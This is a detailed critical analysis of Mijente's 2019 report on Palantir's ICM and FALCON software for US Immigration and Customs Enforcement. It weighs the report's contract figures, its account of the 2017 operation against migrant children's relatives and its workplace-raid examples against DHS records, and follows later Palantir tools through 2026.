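# Mijente's 2019 report "The War Against Immigrants: Trump's Tech Tools Powered by Palantir"

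## What the report is, what it drew on and how it counted the contracts

Mijente's *The War Against Immigrants* is a 46-page report on the American data company Palantir and its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that enforces immigration law inside the United States. Mijente, a non-profit, published it on 8 August 2019. Axios (2019) described the group that morning as a hub for Latinx and Chicanx organisations. Jacinta González, a senior organiser at Mijente, said the aim was to help the public understand what Palantir was, what it did and where it came from.

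Palantir, which the investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 2003, writes software that combines records from many separate databases so that analysts can search them all at once. Its first customers were intelligence agencies and the military. By 2019, ICE was also using two of its systems: Investigative Case Management (ICM), where agents open and keep their case files, and FALCON, a tool for searching those files and much other data. Mijente argued that Donald Trump's deportation campaign had come to rely on these systems, that Palantir had misled the public about this, and that the company owed its position in Washington partly to influential friends.

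ICE, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has two relevant branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates cross-border crime, including money laundering, smuggling, document fraud and the theft of antiquities, and also raids workplaces. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) finds, detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. ICM and FALCON were HSI systems. Palantir cited this when critics tied it to deportations, so its defense depends on how far the software kept the two branches' work separate.

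### Authors and sources

A line under the table of contents credits the research to Empower, LLC, and gives June 2019 as its cut-off, although the chapters cover several events from July. Two other groups, the Immigrant Defense Project and the National Immigration Project, appear only in footnote 33, where Mijente credits them jointly with an earlier report, *Who's Behind ICE?*, from October 2018. The campaign's download page, #NoTechForICE's *War On Immigrants*, names no partner for the 2019 report, and Axios attributed it to Mijente alone. The two groups may have helped informally, but there is no sign that they put their names to it.

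*Who's Behind ICE?* covered a whole industry, and Batista (2025), writing for Mijente, called it the first in a series. Truthout's *How Amazon, Microsoft and Tech Giants Are Powering Trump’s Deportations* took from it the estimate that about a tenth of DHS's $44 billion budget went on managing data. The 2019 report focused on one firm, Palantir, and examined its money and connections in more depth.

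Empower's researchers worked from documents. For ICE's operations they relied mostly on government records that campaigners and journalists had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or similar laws: ICE's planning papers for mass arrests, a seven-page document that Mijente had publicised in May on the operation that led to 443 arrests in 2017, and the emails about raids behind WNYC's *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace* (2019). Five of the fifteen footnotes in the ICE chapter lead to such records. The researchers took the money figures from federal contracting data. For information about people, they used lobbying registers, election filings, ethics disclosures and company registries, and filled gaps with press articles, LinkedIn profiles and recorded talks.

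The ICE chapter cites no interviews conducted by Mijente and includes no reply from Palantir. It cites only one Privacy Impact Assessment, a public document setting out what data a DHS system holds and who may use it, and that one concerns licence plates. DHS had also published assessments of ICM and FALCON, which would have strengthened some of Mijente's points and corrected others.

### How ICM and FALCON worked

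DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016) gives the fullest account of ICM, which replaced part of a database the Customs Service built in 1987. Before opening an investigation, an HSI agent had to search ICM for the person or organisation concerned. If a colleague already had a case open, the system showed that colleague's name and phone number, and the two could decide whether to link their work. Otherwise the agent created a new case file.

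The file held subject records, each describing a person, business, vehicle, vessel, aircraft or thing, along with documents such as interview reports, arrest reports, photographs and video. A person's record could hold a Social Security number, addresses, immigration history, tattoos and reports of suspicious payments. Victims, witnesses, associates and informants could have records, as could suspects, and DHS acknowledged that someone reading a record might mistake a witness for a target. ICM also held ICE's audits of the forms that employers complete to show that their staff may legally work.

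An agent could query other government databases from the same screen. These covered border crossings, foreign students, seized goods, travellers' passport and visa data, reports of large cash transactions, and the FBI's index of warrants and criminal histories. A search covered only ICM unless the agent selected other databases. Some results went straight into the file, and the agent had to copy others by hand. One of the databases, the Enforcement Integrated Database, holds the booking records that both HSI and ERO make when they arrest someone. When an agent entered a booking number, ICM filled in the person's name, address and other details.

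By default, every ICM user, including ERO officers, could see every other user's records, though agents could restrict sensitive cases. DHS wrote in 2016 that ERO officers would manage cases in ICM only when they were seeking a criminal prosecution, and would keep civil deportation cases in the Enforcement Integrated Database. But they would also query ICM for information to support those civil cases. Mijente's report does not quote DHS's statement about these queries, which could have supported its case against Palantir.

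HSI agents and analysts used FALCON to look for connections across everything ICE had loaded into it. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2017) describes how it worked. Some data arrived on a schedule from other government systems, and users added more as they needed it, such as seized digital records, commercial data, public social media posts or tips from the public. The software indexed every word and every string of numbers in the collection and linked each one to the records where it occurred. A phone number in one agent's interview notes would therefore appear next to the same number in a tip or an arrest report, and FALCON could draw the links as a diagram. The people in the system included anyone ICE had arrested, detained or deported.

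ICM passed data to FALCON through a store called the HSI Data Warehouse. Every 24 hours ICM copied its new and edited records to the warehouse, after a supervisor had approved them. The warehouse exported case data to FALCON, also every 24 hours. Mijente was right to treat the two systems as a pair, because what an agent typed into ICM was usually searchable in FALCON within a day or two.

These are the department's own descriptions, which outsiders have had trouble checking. The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017) drew on 2013 funding papers that describe FALCON as a route to CIA data, which the 2017 notice does not mention by name. When a reporter asked ICE in February 2017 for its internal rules on using FALCON, the agency replied that it had found none, though three months later DHS described strong access controls and a robust audit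 function.

### The Pen-Link footnote

Mijente claims that ICM "explicitly provides for the collection of Facebook, WhatsApp, and Twitter" activity, and for live monitoring of phone calls, text messages and web browsing. Footnote 4 cites ICE's justification for buying software from Pen-Link, Ltd. without full competition, under contract HSCETC17C00001.

Pen-Link is a separate company from Palantir, whose contract for ICM has a different number, HSCETC14C00002. ICE announced in *Telecommunications Analysis and Intercept Software* (2016) that it would buy Pen-Link's intercept software directly from the company for HSI's technical operations. Pen-Link's business is live monitoring, and Newsweek reported that one of its products offers "real-time call alerts". The contract in the footnote was also for HSI, and ICE (2021) was still modifying it two years after Mijente's report.

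The footnote's confusion of the two products has some basis, because they were connected. Agents loaded phone records into Pen-Link, which put them into a standard format and passed them to an application inside the ICM environment. The application received a list of who had called whom, when and for how long, sometimes with the location of the phone mast. Some of this data came from wiretaps, but DHS wrote more than once that the application held no content of communications. ICM also held the paperwork for live monitoring. Agents who wanted to record a call filed the request and wrote up the result there. They could also add social media posts and screenshots by hand, including material from private accounts that an undercover agent had befriended, but they could not search social networks from within ICM.

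So ICM stored some of the data that agents had gathered with other surveillance tools, but Mijente wrote that Palantir's system did the surveillance itself. ICE may have added functions to it between 2016 and 2019, though a purchase of Pen-Link's software is weak evidence of that.

Mijente's claim that ICM contained commercial licence-plate-reader data and gave access to more than five billion data points has a similar weakness. In the 2016 assessment, DHS limited ICM's plate data to what came from law enforcement cameras and ruled out querying commercial sources from inside the system. ICE's *Access to Commercially Available LPR Database* (2018) records that the plate contract Mijente cited, from December 2017, bought the right to query a company's database. An agent could copy a sighting from there into an ICM file, but the contract did not put the whole database in ICM.

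### What fills the other pages

Most of the report's pages are about Palantir and its backers. The chapter on ICE takes up about three pages (10 to 12) and follows a five-page political essay and a summary. Later sections cover the federal contracts, police data centres in California, Thiel's circle, Palantir's lobbyists, its early CIA funding, and the defence firm Anduril. The report ends with thirteen pages of annexes on staff, share prices, subsidiaries and donations.

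In the essay, Mijente argued that a firm cannot excuse itself because its own part is small. It compared Palantir and its peers with IBM, which worked for Nazi Germany, and Hugo Boss, which made uniforms for it, and argued that fascism divides up the labour until nobody feels responsible. Mijente appealed above all to technology workers and pointed to 25 September 2019, when the ICM contract came up for renewal. It wanted to start with Palantir because it believed a defeat there would frighten companies less keen on such work, like Google and Microsoft.

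The rest of the argument is about influence. Thiel spent $1,227,700 on Trump's 2016 campaign, according to the report's text, though the rows of the accompanying table add up to $1,252,700. He then sat on the executive committee of the transition team. His former chief of staff, Michael Kratsios, became US Chief Technology Officer. Three aides to the defence secretary, James Mattis, had been Palantir lobbyists or consultants. Trae Stephens, an early Palantir executive and a partner in Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, joined the transition team for the Defense Department and co-founded Anduril in 2017. In 2019 he co-wrote advice urging the Pentagon to buy commercial software, which is what Anduril and Palantir sell. His co-author, Gilman Louie, had run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, and had backed Palantir when other investors would not. Louie has described sketching on a blackboard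 what the product needed to look like.

Filings and the participants' own words support most of these links. It is much harder to show that acquaintance led to contracts, and Mijente conceded that such influence "does not in itself guarantee contracting favors". Its own contract table also weakens the case, because nine of the contracts listed, worth up to $494 million, began before Trump took office, including ICM, which dates from September 2014. Excluding one very large Army contract, those nine account for more than two thirds of the money. The Army contract followed a lawsuit that Palantir filed in 2016 under a 1994 law that entitles sellers of commercial products to compete.

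The California chapter is better supported. Fusion centres are offices where local police and federal agencies pool intelligence, and Mijente wrote that all six in the state used Palantir. It cited contracts for three and, for the centre in Sacramento, a 2014 purchase request from the county sheriff's department. It cited nothing for Orange County's centre or the state's own, but the Sacramento request supports the claim for both. The department wanted Palantir because its centre was the only one in the state network without it and needed it to stay connected. The request is good evidence of how the software spread, but it does not show how often ICE used the connection to find people to deport.

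Anduril is a poor example of the trend the essay warns about, in which technology built for war is brought home and used against immigrants. By Mijente's own account, Anduril designed its surveillance towers for the border and later sold them to the US Marine Corps and Britain's Royal Marines.

### Counting the contracts

The report's best-known figure is that Palantir had "at least 29" active federal contracts worth a combined $1.5 billion. The table behind it has 28 rows. One contract, 47QFCA18F0091 with the General Services Administration, appears twice with the same dates and value but different descriptions, which leaves 27 distinct contracts. The rows total $1,598.6 million, or $1,592.9 million without the repeat.

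| Awarding body | Contracts | Potential value ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 4 | 1,130.3 | 71.0% |
| Justice Department | 8 | 188.5 | 11.8% |
| ICE | 2 | 93.9 | 5.9% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1 | 84.7 | 5.3% |
| Internal Revenue Service | 3 | 45.9 | 2.9% |
| General Services Administration | 2 | 32.8 | 2.1% |
| Commerce, Agriculture, Health | 7 | 17.0 | 1.1% |
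| Total | 27 | 1,592.9 | |

Mijente's total was therefore a little low, and it counted slightly too many contracts. The text also puts the Justice Department total at $175 million, but the rows in the table add up to $188.5 million. The difference matches a single $13.5 million contract, so Mijente probably missed that row when adding. The table also leaves out a $143.8 million Navy award that the text mentions as news from July.

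The column heading, "Potential total value", matters more than any of these slips. It refers to the most a contract can be worth if the agency takes up every optional year and extra. The FALCON contract's $42.3 million covers a period that could run to November 2021, but in August 2019 ICE was committed only until November 2019. The Army contract, which at $876 million makes up more than half of the total, runs to 2028. Adding up these maximums is a fair way to show how much business a company might do with the government, but it doesn't show what the government has paid. The headline on The Next Web's *Study* (2019) nevertheless presented the $1.5 billion as money paid to build ICE's surveillance network.

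ICE's share was $93.9 million, with $51.6 million for ICM and $42.3 million for FALCON. Mijente correctly rounded this to $94 million in the contracts chapter but elsewhere gave ICE's total as "over $150 million". It wrote on pages 2 and 8 that Palantir had "received" that money, but on page 10 that the contracts were "projected" to reach it. No table breaks the larger figure down. The most likely explanation is that it includes contracts that had already ended, since FALCON was in use by 2013 and the contract in the table began only in November 2018. It is unclear from the report whether the $150 million was money spent or another ceiling. The only yearly figure to compare it with is the $20.3 million listed for ICM in DHS's 2018 budget summary, which comes from EPIC, a privacy group that sued ICE for records of its Palantir systems.

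## Arrests of children's relatives and the dispute over which branch of ICE Palantir served

Mijente's main evidence that ICE had used ICM against families came from one operation in the summer of 2017. ICE wrote the plan on 5 May that year, calling the operation the "Unaccompanied Alien Children Human Smuggling Disruption Initiative" and describing it as a joint effort of HSI and ERO. According to The Intercept's *Documents Detail ICE Campaign to Prosecute Migrant Parents as Smugglers* (2019), about 90 percent of children who crossed the border alone ended up with a family member. ICE assumed that relatives had often paid the smugglers and would keep paying unless held accountable, so it decided to arrest them.

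### The plan and how it became public

The operation was to last 90 to 120 days. The heads of HSI's 26 regional offices would work with ERO's 24 field offices to set up teams of HSI agents and ERO deportation officers. ICE's instructions, quoted in The Intercept's *Peter Thiel's Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children*, let each HSI regional head decide how to document a child's arrival but recommended recording every first encounter in Palantir's ICM software. If agents learned enough about the child's relatives, they would send a case through ICM to the team where the relatives lived.

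That team would check databases, visit the relatives and ask whether they had paid a smuggler. It could seek criminal charges. It could also make administrative arrests (for civil immigration violations) of the relatives and of "anybody encountered during the inquiry who is out of status". ICE wanted this finished within 72 hours of finding the child.

The American Immigration Council, working with four other advocacy groups and a law firm, obtained the plan through a FOIA lawsuit about family separation and shared it with The Intercept. The Intercept's first story, on 29 April 2019, did not mention Palantir. Mijente then noticed the plan's references to ICM and compared them with Palantir's statements to the press. In a second story on 2 May, The Intercept credited Mijente with spotting the conflict between the plan and those statements.

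### Who the 443 were

After the first story appeared, ICE sent The Intercept its results up to 21 August 2017: 443 administrative arrests, 35 criminal arrests, and 38 prosecutions that the Justice Department had accepted, on charges that included smuggling and re-entry after deportation. The second story reported a total of 443 arrests, 35 of them criminal, but ICE had listed the two figures separately, which would make 478. On either count, there was fewer than one prosecution for every ten arrests. In December 2017, Gene Hamilton, an architect of the administration's immigration policy, complained in the margin of a memo that "not enough cases were accepted for criminal prosecution" and asked for a longer campaign. The memo also proposed separating families at the border, which gives some support to Mijente's description of the operation as a precursor to family separation.

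Mijente wrote twice, in its summary and in the chapter on ICE, that ICM was used to track down "443 family members" of migrant children. ICE's figures count everyone the teams arrested on civil grounds, including people who happened to be there, so they do not show that all 443 were relatives. Mijente knew this and wrote more carefully in the report's opening essay, where it said that agents also arrested other undocumented people they met, and that 443 people were arrested in total. Three months earlier, on Mijente's website, Chavez (2019), in *Palantir Played Key Role in Arresting Families for Deportation, Document Shows*, had written that it was unclear how many of the 443 were relatives.

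ICE's plan called for a separate count of collateral arrests, meaning arrests of people who were not targets. ICE may therefore have that number, but its statement did not include it.

In the best-documented case, only one of the seven people arrested was a relative of the child. Truthout's *ICE’s Human Smuggling Initiative Targeted Parents and Children* carries a review by Reveal, an investigative newsroom, whose reporters searched more than 1,400 smuggling-related federal court cases from the months during and after the operation and found one that was clearly part of it. In June 2017 a 16-year-old from Guatemala told a Border Patrol officer that he was going to live with his brother-in-law, Miguel Pacheco-Lopez, in Jacksonville, Florida, and gave the address. A week later two HSI agents went to the house. Pacheco-Lopez was out, but they arrested six of his co-workers there for immigration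 violations, then found him in a Walmart. He had wired about $6,000 towards the boy's journey. He pleaded guilty, spent seven months in jail and was back in Guatemala a month after his sentencing.

We can't infer the nationwide proportion from one case, and the operation did reach parents. Reveal also interviewed Wilson, a tree trimmer in Philadelphia, whom ICE arrested in August 2017, less than a year after he took in his 17-year-old daughter. His lawyer suspects that agents picked him because he was her sponsor, the adult who takes in a child who crossed the border alone. ICE would not say whether his arrest was part of the operation, but it confirmed that agents assigned to the operation were working in Pennsylvania that month.

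It is also unclear how much ICM helped to find people. In Jacksonville, the boy provided the address. Wilson had given the government his address when he applied to take in his daughter, who had crossed the border about nine months before ICE wrote the plan. The plan is good evidence that ICM carried cases from the border to the local teams, because ICE gave instructions to do this but only recommended recording the child's arrival. But no published record connects each arrest to an ICM file. Mijente's claim would have been much harder to dispute, and still damaging, if it had said that ICE planned to use ICM in an operation against migrant children's relatives and that the operation led to 443 civil arrests.

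### "We do not work for E.R.O."

Mijente contrasted the plan with a statement Palantir made in December 2018, when the New York Times asked the company about renewing its ICE contract. Palantir replied that the two branches had distinct mandates and added, "We do not work for E.R.O."

Palantir's defense, which relied on the distinction between HSI and ERO, described its contracts accurately. But it also wrongly suggested that software sold to HSI stayed out of civil enforcement. Palantir's critics cared about the distinction between criminal and civil cases, and HSI handled both, even without ERO's involvement. DHS (2016) recorded that HSI used ICM to manage its own civil enforcement as well as its criminal investigations. In the 2017 operation, HSI agents made civil arrests that could lead to deportation.

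The Intercept went further, writing that the plan made explicit ERO's use of ICM. The passages it quotes do not settle whether ERO used the system, since HSI's regional heads decided what went into it and the cases then went to mixed teams. A deportation officer on one of those teams would have been acting on a case that came through Palantir's software, even if the officer never logged in.

Palantir defended its position in two letters in 2020, both prompted by outside campaigns. The first, dated 10 January, was to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which invites companies to answer allegations against them. In it, Palantir (2020) said that HSI was the only part of ICE it worked with. It attributed the "zero tolerance" family separations of 2018 to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), with which it had no contracts. It also wrote that HSI played no role in detention or deportation,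 but accepted that HSI could arrest people at workplaces who might then be handed over to ERO.

Palantir did not mention the 2017 operation in this letter. Its answer on family separation was correct about the border policy but did not address Mijente's example, which was about HSI's arrests of parents and other sponsors inside the country.

In its reply of 13 February, Mijente (2020) called the distinction between the branches "laughable", because Palantir's software was "widely available to anyone within ICE". That was an exaggeration, since DHS had described a narrower role for ERO. Mijente's other point was stronger and more carefully worded than before. It said that ICE had used the software in operations that targeted the relatives of children who crossed alone, but it no longer gave a number.

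Between the letter and the rejoinder, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, made the company's position harder to defend. On 23 January he told CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "finding people in our country who are undocumented" was a "de minimis" part of Palantir's work, though he called the issue legitimate and complex. Vice's *Palantir’s CEO Finally Admits to Helping ICE Deport Undocumented* presented the remark as an admission. CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company’s relationship with government agencies* (Feuer, 2020) reported that Palantir had worked with ICE since 2014 to identify undocumented immigrants.

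Palantir later complained that the press had taken Karp out of context to suggest that ERO used its software for deportations. The company has a point, because the quote does not mention ERO, and HSI also arrests undocumented people. But Karp did say that finding undocumented people was part of the work, and it is hard to see what context would change that.

Palantir sent the second letter, dated 18 September 2020, to Amnesty International, which had asked why DHS's own privacy assessments described ERO as a user. Palantir (2020) replied that the assessments were "simply wrong and misleading" and said it was pressing ICE's privacy office to rewrite them. It said ICM and FALCON were for HSI's exclusive use and were not available to "ERO personnel carrying out ERO functions".

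Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) quotes one of the disputed sentences, "ERO also uses ICM data to inform its civil cases". The assessments are better evidence than Palantir's letter unless user records come out that support the company. Palantir was contradicting its customer's formal account of who used the software and offered no user records or corrected text in support, although it had built the system and might well have known how ICE set up the accounts.

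Amnesty had also asked whether the software helped ERO's civil enforcement when that enforcement grew out of HSI's work, and gave family separation as an example. Palantir again pointed to CBP without mentioning the 2017 operation. Amnesty objected that this answer ignored separations caused by ICE. Elsewhere in the letter, Palantir accepted that HSI's closeness to ERO raised "legitimate and important questions" about its own complicity. It also said it had turned down work for ERO and CBP because it feared human rights violations at the border and disproportionate enforcement inside the country.

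Palantir eventually discussed the operation after *American Dragnet*, a 2022 report from the Center on Privacy & Technology, brought it up. In a letter that June, Palantir (2022) wrote that any HSI agents who took part "would have been expected to log their activities in the ICM system". It said it could not comment on how far HSI had been involved, and repeated that it had no formal relationship with ERO. Since the plan put HSI agents on every team, the statement about logging comes close to conceding that ICE used ICM in the operation.

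### What later evidence shows

In September 2025 The Guardian reported on a 2016 policy memo that required ERO officers serving on HSI task forces to record their work in ICM. The memo is the most direct evidence that ERO officers used the system in the period Mijente wrote about, and it is hard to reconcile with Palantir's claim that only HSI staff did. Palantir's phrase about "ERO functions" would still allow it to argue that an officer on an HSI task force is doing HSI's work. The memo was in force before the 2017 operation, so if ICE regarded that operation's mixed teams as HSI task forces, their deportation officers would have had to use ICM. It is not known whether ICE regarded the teams that way.

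By the time of The Guardian's report, Palantir was working for ERO openly. In April 2025 ICE published a notice, *Investigative Case Management*, saying that ERO "urgently requires" a new set of tools called the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. ICE bought it without competitive bidding by adding it to Palantir's existing order for ICM. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE*, the system was to help ICE choose and find people to deport, track those who left on their own, and organise the logistics of removal. Palantir had until September to deliver a prototype.

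404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces in full an internal Palantir page that explained the change to staff. HSI had replaced FALCON with its own software in late 2022, leaving ICM as Palantir's only HSI program until March 2025. HSI's leaders then asked for help across the whole agency. Palantir spent three weeks on a prototype that would give agents better information about the location and criminal records of people with final deportation orders. It told employees that to support ICE's immigration mission, it had to "expand our aperture beyond HSI's ICM and even HSI" and move into ERO's work.

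The page slightly supports Palantir's earlier defense, because the company told its own staff that the ERO work was substantially different from what it had done before. The page also shows that Palantir had dropped the limit it described to Amnesty in 2020. Palantir acknowledged that there would be "failures in the removal operations process", but argued that better data would make enforcement more accurate and help protect people's legal rights.

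ICE renewed the arrangement on 25 September 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* describes ImmigrationOS as a system ERO was already using, and OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)* lists the award at $29.9 million, including options. That December, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), drawing on procurement filings and anonymous interviews, reported that the software was helping ICE track undocumented immigrants and deport them faster.

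In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed another Palantir tool, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which shows officers possible deportation targets on a map and lets them open a dossier on each one. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* explains that the tool also uses data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies to score how likely an address is to be current. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App* adds that the score runs from 0 to 100 and that officers can select many people at once by drawing a shape on the map. It also cites sworn testimony about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon. An officer in Fugitive Operations, the part of ERO that looks for people to deport, testified that agents had used the app to find "target-rich" areas.

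DHS describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that standardizes addresses and is not a main basis for legally significant decisions. It therefore does not class ELITE as "high impact" AI, a label that would bring stricter rules. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found this hard to reconcile with the testimony about target-rich areas. They also could not establish whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS, although Particle.news reports that procurement records connect the name ELITE to a $29.9 million Palantir agreement.

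According to five ICE officials who spoke to Loftus for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (2026), ELITE was standard by September 2026 on the phone that ICE issues to every deportation officer. One officer hired in the recent surge said that recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. Loftus also found that the government had never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although it had published them for ICM and FALCON.

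In *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, Cox (2026) reported in August on records indicating that ICE wants to load data from LexisNexis, a data broker, into a Palantir system. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for its records on the Palantir tools, much as the American Immigration Council sued for the papers that included the 2017 plan.

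## FALCON in workplace raids and other mass arrest operations

Mijente's argument about the relatives of migrant children rested on ICM, but its argument about workplace raids and other mass arrests relied mainly on FALCON, HSI's search tool, and FALCON mobile, the version agents carried on their phones. Mijente called the app "a critical tool" in ICE raids and gave several operations as examples, though the evidence differs greatly from one to the next.

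### The 7-Eleven raids of January 2018

In the last weeks of 2017, HSI agents in New York were preparing to visit shops across the city's five boroughs. In an email that WNYC obtained under FOIA, a supervisor asked all team leaders to "utilize the FALCON mobile app on your GOV iphones" to "share info with the command center about the subjects encountered in the stores" and to report where each team was. The supervisor sent the email before a briefing on 8 January 2018. Two days after the briefing, ICE raided nearly a hundred 7-Eleven stores around the country, including at least sixteen in New York City.

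This email is the best evidence Mijente had on FALCON. In it, a supervisor explained to colleagues that agents in a shop would use the app during the raid to send details of the people they met to a command centre. The app also let them look up a person's immigration history, family relationships and past border crossings. James Hayes, who once ran HSI's New York office, told WNYC that agents question the people they meet "whether they're targets of the operation or not", and that looking up unknown people on the spot could lead to a breakthrough in an investigation.

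But the email is an instruction, so it doesn't show how much agents used the app on the day or connect it to any particular arrest. It also went only to teams in New York, which had about a sixth of the stores, while Mijente's count of 21 arrests covers the whole country. HSI offices elsewhere may well have received similar orders.

### New York and Tennessee, April 2018

Mijente claimed more about two April 2018 operations than its source supports. It wrote that ICE had instructed agents to activate FALCON mobile just before a six-day operation in New York, with 225 arrests, and a raid on a Tennessee meat plant, with 97. The footnote points to the records behind WNYC's story.

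WNYC describes one relevant email from that month, in which a Palantir employee told a single ICE agent to test the app because of the agent's "possible involvement in an upcoming operation". WNYC does not identify the operation or link the email to the Tennessee raid, which its story mentions elsewhere as an example of how large workplace raids had become. Mijente seems to have inferred the connection from the dates. The agent may have been preparing for one of those two operations, but HSI also investigates drugs, smuggling and much else, so the email could have referred to a different kind of operation.

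Mijente also wrote that Palantir staff at ICE offices in Northern Virginia provided "real-time technical support for raids". WNYC quotes or describes two messages from Palantir staff. One is the April 2018 email. In the other, from April 2017, a support representative explained how to classify an item so that ICM would accept a seized phone's records. Palantir evidently did more than sell a licence. Its employees knew of some operations in advance and helped individual agents with their cases, but neither message shows them helping during a raid.

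### Operation Mega

ICE planned an arrest operation for 17 to 21 September 2017 that its own staff called the largest of its kind in the agency's history. It would involve all 24 ERO field offices and 26 HSI regional offices, and ERO's list had 8,400 targets. Mijente and the Detention Watch Network, a coalition opposed to immigration detention, obtained ICE's approved plan, *Operation MEGA* (2017), by suing under FOIA.

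The operation never took place under that plan. ICE called it off after NBC News reported on it, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Told Agents ‘Happy Hunting!’ as They Prepped for Raid*. Mijente had noted the cancellation in its own summary of the records in July 2019, but its report a month later gave Mega as an example of the mass raids in which "ICE agents use FALCON software".

The report also states that ICE told "all agents participating" in Mega to download FALCON mobile. The plan's wording is weaker, and its passage on FALCON is for HSI, which was to pursue suspected members of the gang MS-13. ICE wanted HSI agents to use FALCON and FALCON mobile consistently. It explained that FALCON held all the gang information from ICM and from EAGLE, the application in which ICE books people it has arrested, and "highly recommended" that offices check the names, addresses and phone numbers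 of their proposed MS-13 targets in FALCON. This passage does not cover the ERO officers who were to go after the 8,400, though ICE withheld parts of the plan, and an email to agents may have gone further.

Other claims about the Mega papers were even looser. In its July summary, Mijente wrote that Palantir's programs were now part of "most" ICE enforcement actions. The press release for the same summary, Detention Watch Network's *Blueprint for Terror*, said "all". Mijente's August report was more cautious and called it "likely" that FALCON played a similar role in all workplace raids. The Mega papers contain the plan for one cancelled operation, so they can't show how often ICE used the software in others.

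Mijente overlooked two passages in the plan that would have supported its argument better. The Justice Department had judged the cases against the MS-13 suspects too weak to prosecute. ICE was therefore recommending FALCON for checks on people it could not yet charge, and for whom immigration law was the obvious alternative. Palantir later described FALCON as a tool for criminal investigations.

The other passage is about ERO's target list. In one version of the plan, ICE intended to query the list in "TECS MOD" to avoid clashes with HSI's cases. TECS MOD was the modernisation program for which ICE had bought ICM, and the name probably means ICM here. If so, ICE intended to run thousands of ERO's deportation targets through a Palantir system.

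Mijente was more accurate about the breadth of such raids. The plan has seven categories of target, and one, people who had committed any chargeable offence, could include anyone who had crossed the border unlawfully. ICE also expected to arrest more than one person at most addresses. The Daily Beast reported that more than 60 percent of the Philadelphia office's arrests were collateral in Cross Check VII, the spring 2017 operation on which ICE modelled Mega. At least for that city, this supports Mijente's statement that such raids often catch as many bystanders as targets.

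### Fallen Hero and the gang operations

Mijente traced this pattern to ICE's first use of Palantir. On 15 February 2011, drug cartel gunmen in Mexico killed an ICE agent, Jaime Zapata. The United States responded with Operation Fallen Hero, which CBS News' *A forceful message to the Mexican Cartels* (2011) described as a sweep of suspected cartel members in the United States and Latin America. Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012) recounts how ICE investigators bought Palantir's software, connected it to their databases and within days found links between cartel members that would otherwise have taken months to find. Seven months later ICE bought licences for 1,150 investigators and analysts, at $7.5 million a year.

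Mijente wrote that 634 of the 1,416 arrests in the first phase were for non-criminal immigration violations, citing congressional testimony by Kumar Kibble, ICE's deputy director. Washingtonian reported a total of only 676 arrests across the United States, Mexico and South America. The two counts may cover different periods or agencies, so Mijente's figures warrant some caution.

If they are right, 45 percent of the arrests were civil, which is a lot for an operation against drug cartels. But that doesn't show that ICE found those 634 people with Palantir's software. Washingtonian describes analysts using it to connect the cartel's important members. An agent who goes to a house looking for one of them can also arrest anyone else there who has no papers, and doesn't need software to do it. Mijente concludes that Palantir had been "a mass deportation tool" from the very start, but this assumes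 that Palantir helped ICE find everyone it arrested.

Palantir's connection to the gang operations is easier to document, because agents recorded gang labels in ICM. In the Mega plan, ICE told agents to classify people as gang members if they admitted membership, had a gang-related conviction, or met two criteria from a list, one of them within the past five years. Meeting one criterion made someone a "gang associate". The criteria included gang tattoos, gang clothing, spending time in an area "notorious for gangs", and being named by an informant, even an untested one. The agent then chose a code in ICM and EAGLE, and could do so without arresting the person. Since FALCON drew on both systems, other agents searching for that person could find the label.

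ICE barred agents from arresting US citizens and permanent residents for gang affiliation alone. Agents could arrest people without legal status for the immigration violation, however weak the evidence of gang affiliation. The plan supports Mijente's claim that HSI "leans on immigration status" to avoid justifying its gang labels.

Civil arrests outnumbered criminal ones in both of Mijente's examples, making up 248 of 475 arrests in Operation Matador in New York and 121 of 214 in one phase of the nationwide Operation Raging Bull. These examples were not typical, since civil arrests made up 42 percent (13,370 of 32,200) across Operation Community Shield, ICE's long-running anti-gang program. In the Raging Bull phase, 64 of those arrested had crossed the border as unaccompanied children.

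### Mississippi, the day before publication

On 7 August 2019, ICE arrested 680 people at food processing plants in Mississippi, in the largest workplace raids in a decade. Mijente published its report the next morning and did not yet have evidence about the raids.

About two months later, Chavez (2019), in *Palantir’s technology used in Mississippi raids where 680 were arrested*, drew on an affidavit that an HSI investigator had filed in federal court to obtain a search warrant. HSI had received many tips from the public that Koch Foods, a chicken processor, was knowingly employing people without permission to work. HSI logged the tips in FALCON Tipline, another Palantir tool. A specialist would enter a tip, search FALCON and other government, commercial and public databases for anyone named in it, and add the results. The search could reveal whether that person was already the subject of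 an open ICE investigation.

According to the affidavit, ICE used Palantir's software early in the investigation. Chavez's headline said it was used in the raids themselves, and Vice wrote that ICE had used Tipline "to plan the raids". Nothing Chavez reports from the affidavit supports either claim. The tips were about one employer, and she cites no record of agents using FALCON mobile at the plants. It is only a guess that they did, though it would not be surprising given the 7-Eleven email.

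### What the arrest figures count

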